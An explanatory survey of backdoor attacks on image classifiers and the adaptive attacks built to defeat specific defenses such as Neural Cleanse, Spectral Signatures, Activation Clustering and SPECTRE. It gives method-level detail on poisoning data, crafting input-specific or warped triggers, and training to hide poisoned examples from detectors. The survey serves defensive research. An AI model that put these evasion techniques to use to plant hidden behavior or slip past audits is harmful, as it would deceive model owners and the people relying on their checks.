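# Adaptive backdoor attacks that evade detection and removal

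## What a backdoor is and what makes an attack adaptive

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behavior that appears only when an input meets a condition chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The trigger may be a sticker in a photograph, a faint pattern spread over a whole image, or a phrase in a text. On all other inputs the model behaves as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is planted code that lets an intruder in, for example with a private password. In a neural network, the backdoor is in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a line of code that someone could find. It usually shares those weights with everything useful the network has learned.

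Attackers can plant backdoors because few people build a model entirely by themselves. Most people gather training examples from sources they cannot vet, rent the training from a cloud company, or download a finished model and adapt it. Researchers first described the attack in 2017 and published the first defenses in 2018. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defenses that had appeared since then. Many of those defenses work well against the backdoors their designers had in mind, but they may not work against an attacker who has read the paper describing them.

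### The simplest case

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put backdoors in image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. They copied some of the training images, added a small patch to each copy, changed its label to a wrong class they had chosen (the target class), and trained the network on the originals and copies together. Because the patch is the one thing the mislabeled images share, the network learns to associate it with the target class.

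Gu and colleagues backdoored a network trained on a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the network failed to give the false answer on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then used a trigger about the size of a Post-it note on American traffic signs, and the network classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Finally, they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

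*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports the three numbers that describe an attack of this kind for one experiment. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes of 5,000 each, and altered 150 of those images using the BadNets method.

- The poison rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered: 150 / 50,000 = 0.3%.
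- Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. It came to 91.5%, against 92.0% for the same network without poisoning.
- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. It was 99.9%.

An owner who measures 91.5% clean accuracy has little reason to suspect a backdoor. Another attack in the same experiments left clean accuracy at 92.1%, slightly above that of the unpoisoned network.

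ASR and poison rate both depend on the choice of denominator. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) measures ASR only over test images outside the target class, while the formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses all test images. With ten equal classes, the second method gives even a model with no backdoor an ASR of roughly 10%, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues report the poison rate as a share of the target class alone, so their 6% is 0.6% of the whole training set.

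### Hiding the trigger and hiding the label

BadNets-style poisoning is called dirty-label poisoning because the altered images carry false labels, which anyone inspecting them can see. Turner and colleagues showed that a person would need to inspect only a small part of the training set to find some of the poisoned images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fit its image. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 poisoned ones, several of them plainly mislabeled.

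One response is to make the trigger hard to see. In the Blend attack, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a pattern *k* faintly into the entire image *x*:

x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. The attacker can keep α low in the training images, which someone may review, and raise it when using the backdoor, because a stronger pattern works more reliably. On a face-recognition set of about 600,000 images, 115 blended images, still with false labels, were enough to bring the ASR above 80%.

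Clean-label poisoning removes that clue as well, because every altered image keeps its correct label. Turner and colleagues tried the obvious method, putting the patch only on images that really belonged to the target class, but the network mostly ignored the patch because it could already recognize those images by ordinary features such as a bird's shape. Even when they poisoned a quarter of the class (1,250 images), the ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

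They addressed this by making the images harder to recognize before adding the patch, either by perturbing the pixels slightly or by using a generative model to shift the picture toward another class. In both cases, they kept the changes small enough that a person would still agree with the label. With the pixel perturbations, 75 images gave an ASR above 50% for half the classes. To check why this worked, they removed the patch from those training images. The network still misclassified them, so it had been relying on the patch.

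*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) summarizes the literature as showing that clean-label attacks, which keep the correct labels, generally need a higher poison rate and still reach a lower ASR. One exception is the clean-label attack in *Narcissus* (2022), which poisons 0.05% of the training set, a sixth of the rate in the CIFAR-10 example above, and requires only representative examples of the target class.

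### What the attacker controls

A data-only attacker can alter some training examples and controls nothing else. Chen and colleagues assumed an especially weak attacker of this kind, who has never seen the model or the rest of the training data, such as one dishonest member of a data-collection team. Turner and colleagues gave their main attacker the same limited control but much more knowledge, including the network's design and the training procedure. An attacker's knowledge and control can vary separately, so a claim about an attack needs to include both.

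Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train a model. The company can change anything about the training run and even set the weights by hand. The customer fixes the architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and connections, and accepts the model only if it does well on test data the company has never seen. The fixed architecture rules out the most direct attack, which is to add a second small network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's answer. A malicious company therefore has to build the trigger detector into the weights of the customer's architecture.

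Abbasi and colleagues describe other attackers with more access, who tamper with the weights of a finished model, poison a shared model through one participant's updates, or flip single bits in the memory of the device that runs the model. An attacker may also insert malicious code into the training software. A supply-chain attacker supplies the finished model, its architecture, or the software that trains or compiles it.

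An attack that succeeds with one kind of access does not show that an attacker with less access could succeed. When Qi and colleagues tested three attacks with more elaborate triggers (a slight warping of the image, a fake reflection, a faint wave pattern) using only poisoned data, they had to raise the poison rate to 2%, or 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, to get a meaningful ASR. They also noted that earlier attackers who hid their poisoned images from checks on the network's internals had mostly done so by changing the training objective. An attacker who can only poison data cannot change that objective, so those results left open whether poisoned data alone could hide the images from such checks. A result obtained with poisoned data alone does carry over to an attacker who runs the training, because that attacker can also poison the data.

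Defenders also have limited access. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training set to inspect, and nearly 60% of the defenses in Abad and colleagues' review work on the model after training.

### What defenders look for

Defenses against backdoors fall into a handful of families. In each, the defender relies on an assumption about what a backdoor looks like.

| Defense | What the defender does | What the defender assumes |
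|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Scores every training example and removes or inspects the suspicious ones | Poisoned examples stand out, for instance through a label that does not fit |
| Inspecting activations | Compares the latent representations of examples in one class, meaning the vectors of internal activations the network computes for them, and looks for a separate group | Poisoned and clean examples of the same class form distinct clusters |
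| Trigger inversion | Searches by optimization for a pattern that pushes any image into a given class, and suspects a class for which an unusually small pattern is enough | One small, fixed pattern works on every image |
| Pruning | Deletes neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs | The backdoor sits in a few neurons with no other job |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on trusted data | More clean training overwrites the backdoor |
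| Checking inputs at run time | Disturbs each incoming input, for instance by laying other images over it, and flags those whose prediction barely changes | The trigger overpowers everything else in the input |

Pruning and fine-tuning are both forms of purification, in which the defender changes a suspect model so that its backdoor no longer works. The families of defenses also overlap in practice. For example, a defender often inspects activations to filter the training data, then trains a new model on what is left.

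These assumptions came from observation. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network that fired only when the sticker was present, and pruning defenses rely on such neurons. Qi and colleagues plotted the latent representations for six earlier attacks and found that the poisoned images separated from the clean ones in all six. But these are properties of particular attacks, and the definition of a backdoor doesn't require them.

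Some of the assumptions were doubtful from the start. Gu and colleagues had already retrained the last layers of their American network on clean images of Swedish signs, a mild form of fine-tuning, and the sticker still lowered its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. Defenders who assumed that poisoned examples stand out also differed on how. Turner and colleagues' filter looked for images on which a network trained on trusted data had an unusually high loss, the measure of how far a prediction is from the label. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a later defense, uses the network being trained on the poisoned data and isolates the examples with the lowest loss, on the theory that a trigger is easier to learn than the object in the image.

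### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it will face. The idea developed in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to fool a model nobody has tampered with. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets out the strict version. The defender specifies the defense completely, and the attacker then builds an attack that exploits everything known about it within the threat model, which states what the attacker knows and controls. If the defender later changes the defense, the attacker can design a new attack in response.

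Designers can test a defense against adaptive attacks and still miss its weaknesses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen published defenses and got around all of them, although the designers had run adaptive tests on nearly all. A common fault was that designers reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without reworking it for their own. The problem is more basic for backdoor defenses, whose designers almost never test against an attacker who knows the defense, according to Abad and colleagues.

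Unlike with adversarial examples, the attacker has to plant a backdoor before the defender examines the data or the model, and cannot adjust it once the check has run. But the attacker can know the defense method in advance. About 80% of the defense papers in Abad and colleagues' review come with source code, so an attacker with enough computing power can test drafts of the backdoor against the published defense before planting one.

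An attack that is merely new to a defense is a weaker test than one optimized against it. An unfamiliar trigger shows whether the defense generalizes, but it may get through by luck. The Blend attack, for example, is older than any of these defenses, so it wasn't designed to beat them. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a 2018 defense called Activation Clustering, which looks for a separate cluster in each class, removed none of the blended images when there were 150 and 85% of them when there were 300.

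An attack is also adaptive only toward the defenses it was designed to evade. Qi and colleagues built a patch attack to defeat defenses that inspect activations, and its ASR was still 94.8% after the strongest of those defenses had cleaned the training set. Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion defense that the attack did not target, cut its ASR to 2.2%. These results are not evidence that backdoor defenses fail in general or that Neural Cleanse resists informed attackers.

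In a fair test, the attack must still work after the defense has been applied, and the model must keep its clean accuracy. Evasion alone proves little, because a model with no backdoor would also evade detection. Concealment often weakens the attack. Before any defense, a second attack by Qi and colleagues, a disguised version of Blend, had an ASR of 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for plain Blend. An attack also fails if the model loses much clean accuracy, because the buyer in Gu and colleagues' scenario would reject the model.

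Defenses should also be judged on both ASR and clean accuracy. When Qi and colleagues tested Neural Attention Distillation, a purification method, it reduced the ASR of the plain BadNets attack to 3.1% but also lowered clean accuracy from 91.5% to 83.1%. Detectors also have a false positive rate, the share of clean models or inputs they wrongly flag. Spectral Signatures, an early filter based on activations, removed 15% of a training set that contained no poison.

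## Triggers designed to defeat trigger reconstruction

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presented the first method that used trigger inversion to tell a backdoored image classifier from a clean one. The defender searches for a trigger and needs only the finished model, some correctly labeled images and enough computing power. Attackers soon designed triggers that this search could not find, and later work on trigger inversion has largely been an attempt to catch them.

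### How Neural Cleanse works

Getting a clean classifier to label images from every other class as airplanes takes a large change to the images. In a backdoored classifier, adding the trigger is enough to get any image labeled as the target class. The smallest change that sends every image to that class is therefore no bigger than the trigger, which attackers keep small so that people won't notice it. Wang and colleagues look for a class that images can be moved into with an unusually small change.

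The defender starts by picking one class, *y*, and treating it as a possible target. The search then has two unknowns. The mask *m* gives each pixel a number between 0 (leave the pixel alone) and 1 (replace it completely), and the pattern *Δ* gives the replacement colors. Applying them to an image *x* produces

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

This has the same form as the formula for the Blend attack, with a separate α for every pixel. The search looks for the mask and pattern that do best on a set of clean images:

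minimize over m and Δ: ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction, ℓ is the loss, |m| is the sum of the mask values, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on mask size. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the reconstructed trigger still sends more than 99% of the clean images to *y*. They repeat the search for every class, which gives one mask size per class.

The last step is a test for outliers. They take the median of the mask sizes, measure how far each size lies from it, and take the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). Each class then gets an anomaly index:

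anomaly index = |mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. A class counts as infected if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose ten classes have mask sizes 20, 85, 88, 92, 95, 97, 100, 104, 108 and 110. The median is 96. The distances from it are 76, 11, 8, 4, 1, 1, 4, 8, 12 and 14, and their median (the MAD) is 8. The class at 20 has an index of 76 / (1.4826 × 8), or about 6.4, so the defender flags it. If the attacker instead uses a trigger that no small mask can reproduce, the best mask for that class might have size 90. The median is still 96, but the MAD falls to 7 and the class's index to 6 / (1.4826 × 7), or about 0.6. The defender now flags no classes, although the backdoor works as well as before.

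Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored models, four of them made with BadNets. All six scored above 3, and the matching clean models all scored below 2. The method identified the right class each time, but it also wrongly flagged 23 other classes in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes.

The recovered trigger is the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor, which may not be the attacker's trigger. In the BadNets models, it appeared in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly like it. In the other two models, whose makers had tailored the trigger to particular neurons, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was far smaller, with a mask size of 311 against 3,481 in one case. Wang and colleagues could still use it to remove the backdoor. They briefly retrained each model on clean images, adding the recovered trigger to a fifth of them and keeping the correct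 labels, and the ASR fell to 6.7% or less in all six models. Retraining on clean images alone left it above 93% in the BadNets models.

They also found conditions where the method fails. On German traffic signs, the infected class stopped standing out once the trigger grew past 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. Detection also became very hard when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, because small masks were no longer unusual. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes failures in simpler cases. The search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss an ordinary patch, and it can find a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody poisoned. One such trigger looked like an airplane.

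Trigger reconstruction assumes that one fixed trigger works on every input and that a small mask and a pattern can describe it. Attackers have designed triggers to violate each of these assumptions.

### A different trigger for every image

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) replaces the fixed trigger with a separate one for each image. The attacker controls the whole training run and trains the classifier together with a generator that produces the triggers. The generator would otherwise produce the same pattern for every image, so the training objective rewards different triggers for different images. The classifier also trains on correctly labeled images that carry a trigger made for another image, so it learns to respond to a trigger only on the image it was made for.

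Nguyen and Tran's attack had a success rate between 99.3% and 99.8% on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and clean accuracy was about the same as for models without a backdoor. When they put a trigger made for one image on a different image, the classifier still gave the correct answer 88.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and more often on the other two datasets. Neural Cleanse gave all three models an anomaly index below 2, the threshold above which it flags a model as backdoored.

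Nguyen and Tran also trained a CIFAR-10 model without the mismatched images, which provides the best evidence of why Neural Cleanse failed. This model had the same clean accuracy and ASR as before, but a trigger made for one image now worked on almost any other. Neural Cleanse detected it, with an anomaly index of 9.43. Reusable triggers were the only difference between the two models, so they explain the detection.

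The attack has practical drawbacks. Nguyen and Tran admit that their triggers look unnatural, and the attacker can no longer print one sticker and use it everywhere.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced ISSBA, an attack that gives each image its own trigger and requires the attacker only to poison the training data. It borrows from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. An encoder network writes a short string into each image as faint noise that depends on the image. The victim trains on the poisoned data in the usual way, and the victim's model learns to associate the hidden string with the target class. The string is always the same, but the noise that encodes it differs between images, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it.

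This attacker does not control training but does leave evidence in the data. Li and colleagues altered and relabeled 10,000 of their 100,000 photographs, a poison rate of 10%, far above the 0.3% in the earlier BadNets example. A defender can also look for the attack in the network's activations, and *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) reports that such a detector did significantly better against ISSBA than existing defenses.

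### Triggers that a mask cannot describe

An attacker can also keep a single trigger for all images but choose one that the formula in Neural Cleanse cannot express. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight, smooth warping of the whole picture. Warping moves existing pixels, so its effect on the color at any point depends on what the picture shows there, and no single pattern of replacement colors can imitate it.

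People are also bad at noticing the warp. Nguyen and Tran explained the attack to 40 volunteers and asked them to sort altered traffic signs from genuine ones. The volunteers were wrong 28% of the time, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier kinds of trigger. The backdoor also worked on 96% of 50 warped images that Nguyen and Tran displayed on a screen and photographed with a phone.

The attack success rate was between 98.8% and 99.9% on four datasets, and Neural Cleanse flagged none of the models. On digits and CIFAR-10, the backdoored models had lower scores than clean ones, so lowering the detection threshold would flag the clean models first.

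Warping alone did not evade Neural Cleanse. Networks trained the ordinary way learned to recognize small pixel-level traces left by the warping rather than the warp itself. Neural Cleanse found a sparse scatter of points that reproduced those traces and flagged the models. Nguyen and Tran then added training images with other, random warps and their correct labels, so that the network had to learn the exact warp used as the trigger. After that, the pattern Neural Cleanse recovered for the airplane class resembled the one from a clean model, which was large and shaped like an airplane.

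Faint triggers can also escape detection. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adjusts the opacity of its triggers and reports indices from 0.09 to 1.76 on six datasets, all under the threshold of 2. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports maximum indices of 0.81 and 1.65 for two versions of its attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.32 for a clean model.

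Neural Cleanse did detect the second version on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with more classes. The paper still counts this as a success for the attack, because Neural Cleanse failed to recover the true triggers. That is reasonable if the defender wants to use the recovered trigger to repair the model. But the attack failed against a defender who only has to decide whether to accept the model, since that defender would have rejected it.

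### Triggers limited to some classes or split into parts

Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works on images from every class. An attacker can evade it with a trigger that works on only some classes, as TaCT does. For example, a sticker might make the model classify trucks as airplanes but have no effect on cats. According to *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas et al., 2025), TaCT also makes the network's internal representations of triggered images harder to tell from those of clean images.

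Wang and colleagues had foreseen such source-specific triggers. They proposed searching separately for every pair of source and target classes, and this worked on the one pair of digits they tested. But a full search of their face-recognition model took 5.2 hours for 1,283 possible targets, and searching every pair at the same speed would take 1,283 times as long, or about nine months. They suggested a divide-and-conquer search that would be much faster, but left its evaluation to future work.

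Searching pair by pair also assumes that the trigger is the same for every image in the source class. A later attack called SSDT violates that assumption as well, because its triggers are source-specific and vary from image to image. Xu and colleagues measured its ASR at 90.3% on CIFAR-10.

An attacker can instead make every class a target with an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger causes the model to label inputs from each class as the next class. There may then be no uninfected classes to compare against. Nguyen and Tran tested both of their attacks in this form, and Neural Cleanse again failed to detect them. The attacks were somewhat weaker, though, with ASR as low as 93.2% for input-aware triggers and 78.6% for warping.

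Splitting a trigger into parts counters Neural Cleanse less directly. In the distributed backdoor attack, as Abbasi and colleagues describe it, the attacker spreads the pattern over several participants in a shared training scheme, so that no single contribution looks conspicuous to someone checking them. This should help less against a defender who searches the finished model, because the assembled pattern can still be one fixed trigger that works on every image. Composite triggers, which need several elements to appear together, may be harder to find because the mask has to cover all the elements. If that makes the mask large enough, the target class no longer stands out, as with the large squares in Wang and colleagues' tests.

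Wang and colleagues also tested a backdoor with nine triggers, small squares in different positions that each caused the model to predict the same target class. A single search found only one of them, but three rounds of searching and retraining brought the ASR of all nine below 5%, so using several triggers only made the defense take longer.

### Searching beyond pixels

Defenders responded by widening the search. Xu and colleagues describe three of the resulting methods:

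- FeatureRE searches in the network's latent representations as well as in its input, on the assumption that triggered images form a separate group there.
- Unicorn adds a transformation function to the search, so that it can cover triggers that do more than lay a pattern over the image.
- BTI-DBF trains a generator to produce triggers, much as the input-aware attacker does. The generator tries to change the features associated with the backdoor while leaving the ordinary features of the image alone.

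All three can handle triggers that vary between images, and BTI-DBF can also handle all-to-all attacks. According to Xu and colleagues, FeatureRE and BTI-DBF can detect input-aware triggers and WaNet. Those attacks hide the trigger in the pixels, but the triggered images still separate from clean ones inside the network. Xu and colleagues suspect that these two facts are connected, because the network may need stronger internal features to respond reliably to a very slight change in the pixels.

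Detecting a backdoor is easier than recovering its trigger accurately enough to remove the backdoor. In a test of 12 attacks against 17 defenses, Xu and colleagues retrained backdoored CIFAR-10 models using the triggers that BTI-DBF recovered. They also fine-tuned the same models on clean data alone.

| Attack | ASR before defense | ASR after ordinary fine-tuning | ASR after retraining with BTI-DBF's trigger |
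|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware triggers | 97.1% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| SSDT | 90.3% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Disguised Blend (Qi and colleagues) | 99.7% | 98.7% | 7.1% |
| Blend | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |

BTI-DBF reduced the ASR to low levels for the three attacks with varying, warped or source-specific triggers, but ordinary fine-tuning removed those backdoors too. These results are therefore not evidence that BTI-DBF found the right triggers. The disguised version of Blend is a better test, because ordinary fine-tuning barely affected it and BTI-DBF cut its ASR to 7.1%. The comparison is still imperfect, because BTI-DBF had 5% of the training data and ordinary fine-tuning had 1%.

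Plain Blend survived completely. It uses the same pattern for every image, so a method that works on more complicated triggers may still fail on simple ones. Xu and colleagues themselves warn that a recovered trigger is not guaranteed to be the real one.

### Recent results

Xu and colleagues also designed a supply-chain attack, Grond, to evade several families of defenses at once. Its trigger is a faint perturbation that exploits features the network already associates with the target class. The perturbation is the same for every image, unlike the triggers that defeated Neural Cleanse in 2020, which varied between images. The attacker also spreads the backdoor over many of the network's weights during training, which makes the network's internal representations of triggered images harder to distinguish from those of clean ones.

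Five trigger-inversion detectors were tested on 60 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, 20 at each of three poison rates. BTI-DBF flagged 11 of the 60, Neural Cleanse flagged 8, and Tabor, a method similar to Neural Cleanse, flagged 7. FeatureRE and Unicorn flagged none. The few detections are hard to interpret because a detector with a modest false positive rate would also flag a few out of 60 clean models.

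Xu and colleagues think FeatureRE probably failed because it depends on triggered images forming a separate group. Unicorn tended to report every class as a backdoor target, even in models trained only on clean data, so defenders could not use its warnings to decide which models to reject.

The attack's designers obtained these results on one dataset and one type of network, but the results fit the wider literature. Abbasi and colleagues concluded in their 2025 survey that reconstruction works against reusable patches and struggles with input-aware and sample-specific triggers. Attack researchers still test against Neural Cleanse. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents an attack on pretrained vision encoders, includes a version of it that ranks classes by the average size of the recovered mask. Evading such a test is weak evidence that a new attack is hard to detect, because input-aware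 triggers evaded the original Neural Cleanse in 2020 and defenders have since developed methods that can catch them.

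## Poisoned examples that resemble clean ones inside the network

Warped and input-aware triggers defeated searches over pixels, but images carrying them still separated from clean images in the network's activations. Some defenses use this separation to filter training data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, deletes the images whose activations stand apart from the rest of their class, and retrains.

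These defenses assume that images labeled as the target class form two clusters, one clean and one poisoned, while images in any other class form only one. Qi and colleagues call this the latent separability assumption. Some detectors for language-model backdoors, covered in a later section, also depend on activations.

### How defenders filter the data

If an attacker adds a trigger to a photograph of a truck and labels it "airplane", the network has to give the image the same label as a real airplane, but from different features. The real airplane's representation reflects its wings and fuselage, while the poisoned image's reflects the truck and the trigger.

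Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why the gap between the groups is usually wide. The trigger has to outweigh all the truck features, so the network learns an unusually strong signal for it. The network can also learn the trigger as a separate rule, unrelated to how it recognizes airplanes, in which case nothing in training draws the two groups together.

Four filters use this gap:

- Spectral Signatures (2018) finds the direction *v* along which the representations in a class vary most. It scores each image by its distance from the class mean μ along that direction: score(x) = ((h(x) − μ)·v)², where h(x) is the latent representation. If the poisoned group is large and distant enough, *v* points from one group to the other and the poisoned images get the highest scores. The defender deletes the top scorers in every class.
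- Activation Clustering (2018) compresses the representations to between 10 and 15 numbers and splits each class into two clusters. The algorithm produces two clusters even when a class is clean, so the defender needs a further check. One option is to train a network without one of the clusters and use it to classify the images left out. Poisoned images should then go back to their true classes.
- SCAn (2021) treats each representation as a class identity plus ordinary variation between images, and tests whether a class contains two groups.
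- SPECTRE (2021) refines the spectral approach with robust statistics, which a minority of bad data points cannot easily distort. It deletes images only from the most suspicious class, so it loses few clean ones.

### Training the network to remove the gap

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, assumed an attacker who controls the training run. Their attacker adds a discriminator, a small second network that takes the latent representation H(x) and predicts whether the image x carries the trigger. The two networks train against each other:

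classifier minimizes: ℓ(f(x), y) − λ·ℓ_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

discriminator minimizes: ℓ_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

Here B(x) is 1 for a triggered image and 0 for a clean one, D(H(x)) is the discriminator's prediction, and ℓ_D is the loss on that prediction. The first term trains the classifier to give the right label to clean images and the attacker's label to triggered ones. The second term is subtracted, which trains the classifier to produce representations that the discriminator gets wrong, and λ sets the weight of this term. If the discriminator can no longer tell triggered images from clean ones, a filter that works on the same representations should fail too.

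Tan and Shokri tested the attack with two network designs on both CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, poisoning 5% of the training images with a white square. The table gives the range over the four combinations.

| Defense and measure | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained with the discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures: poison left in the data | 0.6–2.4% | 46.9–68.5% |
| Spectral Signatures: ASR after retraining | 0–1.5% | 89.9–97.3% |
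| Activation Clustering: match between clusters and true groups (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.979–0.998 | 0.001–0.642 |
| Activation Clustering: ASR after retraining | 0–1.9% | 74.3–96.2% |

Tan and Shokri got these results even though they gave the defender some help. They gave Spectral Signatures the true share of poisoned images, and for Activation Clustering they always deleted the cluster with more poison. On CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures deleted 46.5% of the target class and left 46.9% of the poison with one network design and 63.0% with the other. This is about as good as deleting the same number of images at random, which would have left about 53.5%.

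They also tested the pruning step from Neural Cleanse, which removes the neurons whose average activation differs most between clean and triggered images. Pruning had already failed against the ordinary backdoor in two of the four combinations, so those two can't show whether the new attack resists pruning any better. For one network on CIFAR-10, pruning removed the ordinary backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It removed the backdoor trained with the discriminator only after clean accuracy had fallen to 20%, where guessing gives 10%. The attacker needed 1,000 passes through the training data to achieve this resistance, compared with 30 to evade the two filters.

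A version of the attack designed only to withstand pruning did so better. The attacker shrinks the activations of the neurons that carry the backdoor, so that pruning removes useful neurons first. On traffic signs, the attack success rate rose as pruning continued, because removing useful neurons made the backdoor's signal relatively stronger.

The attack evaded the two filters in these tests because the attacker had trained the network that computed the representations. A defender who trained a new network on the same data would face the ordinary case, in which both filters worked almost perfectly. The attack therefore threatens a customer who receives a finished model and uses it to audit the data, but not one who trains the network.

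### Hiding the poison with data alone

Qi and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the defender trains the network and the attacker can only alter some of the data. Their attacks combine three changes to ordinary poisoning.

The most important technique is to put the trigger on additional images and keep their correct labels. For example, some trucks with the trigger are labeled "airplane" and others are labeled "truck". The network can't fit both groups by relying on the trigger alone, so it has to combine the trigger with other details of the image. The representation of a poisoned truck then mixes trigger and truck features, which brings it closer to the representations of clean images.

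The correctly labeled images also weaken the backdoor, because they teach the network that the trigger often doesn't change the label. Qi and colleagues compensate by using a weaker trigger in the training data than at test time. The network learns to ignore the weak trigger some of the time, but the full trigger usually still works because it produces a stronger signal than the weak one.

They also vary the trigger from one training image to the next. Poisoned images that share one pattern tend to cluster in the latent space, so varying the pattern should spread them out.

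Adaptive-Blend, the disguised version of Blend, adds a random part of the blended pattern to each training image at lower strength. Adaptive-Patch adds one of several faint patches to each training image and combines patches at full strength during the attack.

Qi and colleagues compared these attacks with six earlier ones on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 falsely labeled images, except the label-consistent attack by Turner and colleagues, which used 150 poisoned images with correct labels. SPECTRE was the strongest of the four filters.

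| Attack | ASR before defense | Poison removed by SPECTRE | ASR after retraining | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 100% | 0.8% | 0.47 |
| Blend | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% | 0.26 |
| Label-consistent | 93.6% | 100% | 1.6% | 0.40 |
| Input-aware triggers | 97.5% | 99.8% | 7.7% | 0.44 |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 100% | 1.0% | 0.39 |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 100% | 1.7% | 0.29 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0.11 |
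| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 0% | 94.8% | 0.09 |

The silhouette score measures how far apart the clean and poisoned groups are. For each image, it is (b − a)/max(a, b), where *a* is the average distance to images in its own group and *b* is the average distance to images in the other group. A score near 0 means the groups overlap. Both adaptive attacks scored well below all six earlier ones.

As in Tan and Shokri's tests, the defender had information that a real one would lack. SPECTRE deleted 225 images, one and a half times the number of falsely labeled ones. Against Adaptive-Patch, it deleted only clean images.

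The other three filters did no better overall. Spectral Signatures removed 13.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 10.0% of the Adaptive-Patch poison, while Activation Clustering and SCAn removed none of either. But those two had also missed plain Blend at this poison rate, so their failure on Adaptive-Blend is little evidence that the disguise works. SPECTRE's failure is much stronger evidence because it had caught every earlier attack.

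The table understates how many images the adaptive attacks alter. Adaptive-Blend adds 150 correctly labeled triggered images and Adaptive-Patch adds 300, bringing their poison rates to 0.6% and 0.9%, compared with 0.3% for BadNets. SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7% of the poison when Qi and colleagues gave BadNets, Blend, ISSBA, input-aware triggers and the label-consistent attack 300 poisoned images each.

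### Which changes matter

Qi and colleagues tested the parts of Adaptive-Blend by removing them separately. When they left out the correctly labeled images, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison and retraining cut the ASR to 9.1%. When they left out the weaker and varied triggers, SPECTRE removed 28.0%, but the ASR was 52.1% before any defense and 32.5% after it. Using plain Blend with fewer poisoned images was not a substitute for these techniques, because SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poisoned images when the training set contained only 50.

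Using more correctly labeled images conceals the attack better but weakens it. With 200 of them, SPECTRE removed none of Adaptive-Blend's poison, and the attack success rate without a defense was 74.1%. With 450, that rate fell to 56.5%.

Qi and colleagues also added the correctly labeled images to a distributed attack they had not designed, which splits its trigger into single pixels. The share of poison removed by SPECTRE fell from 64% to 10%, and the ASR after retraining rose from 2.4% to 62.5%.

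TaCT, the source-specific attack from the previous section, also includes triggered images with correct labels, yet SPECTRE removed all of its poison. TaCT takes those images from a few chosen classes so that the trigger works on one source class. Qi and colleagues instead take them at random from every class, which prevents the network from learning a simple rule for when the trigger changes the label. When TaCT also used varied triggers, SPECTRE still removed at least 90% of the poison.

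### Where the attacks weaken

Adaptive-Blend has a lower ASR than plain Blend before any defense is applied, and it works only within a limited range of poison rates. Its ASR was 18.1% with 50 falsely labeled images and 58.2% with 100. With 1,000, both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect, because the trigger appears so often in training that the network learns a strong signal for it despite the correctly labeled images.

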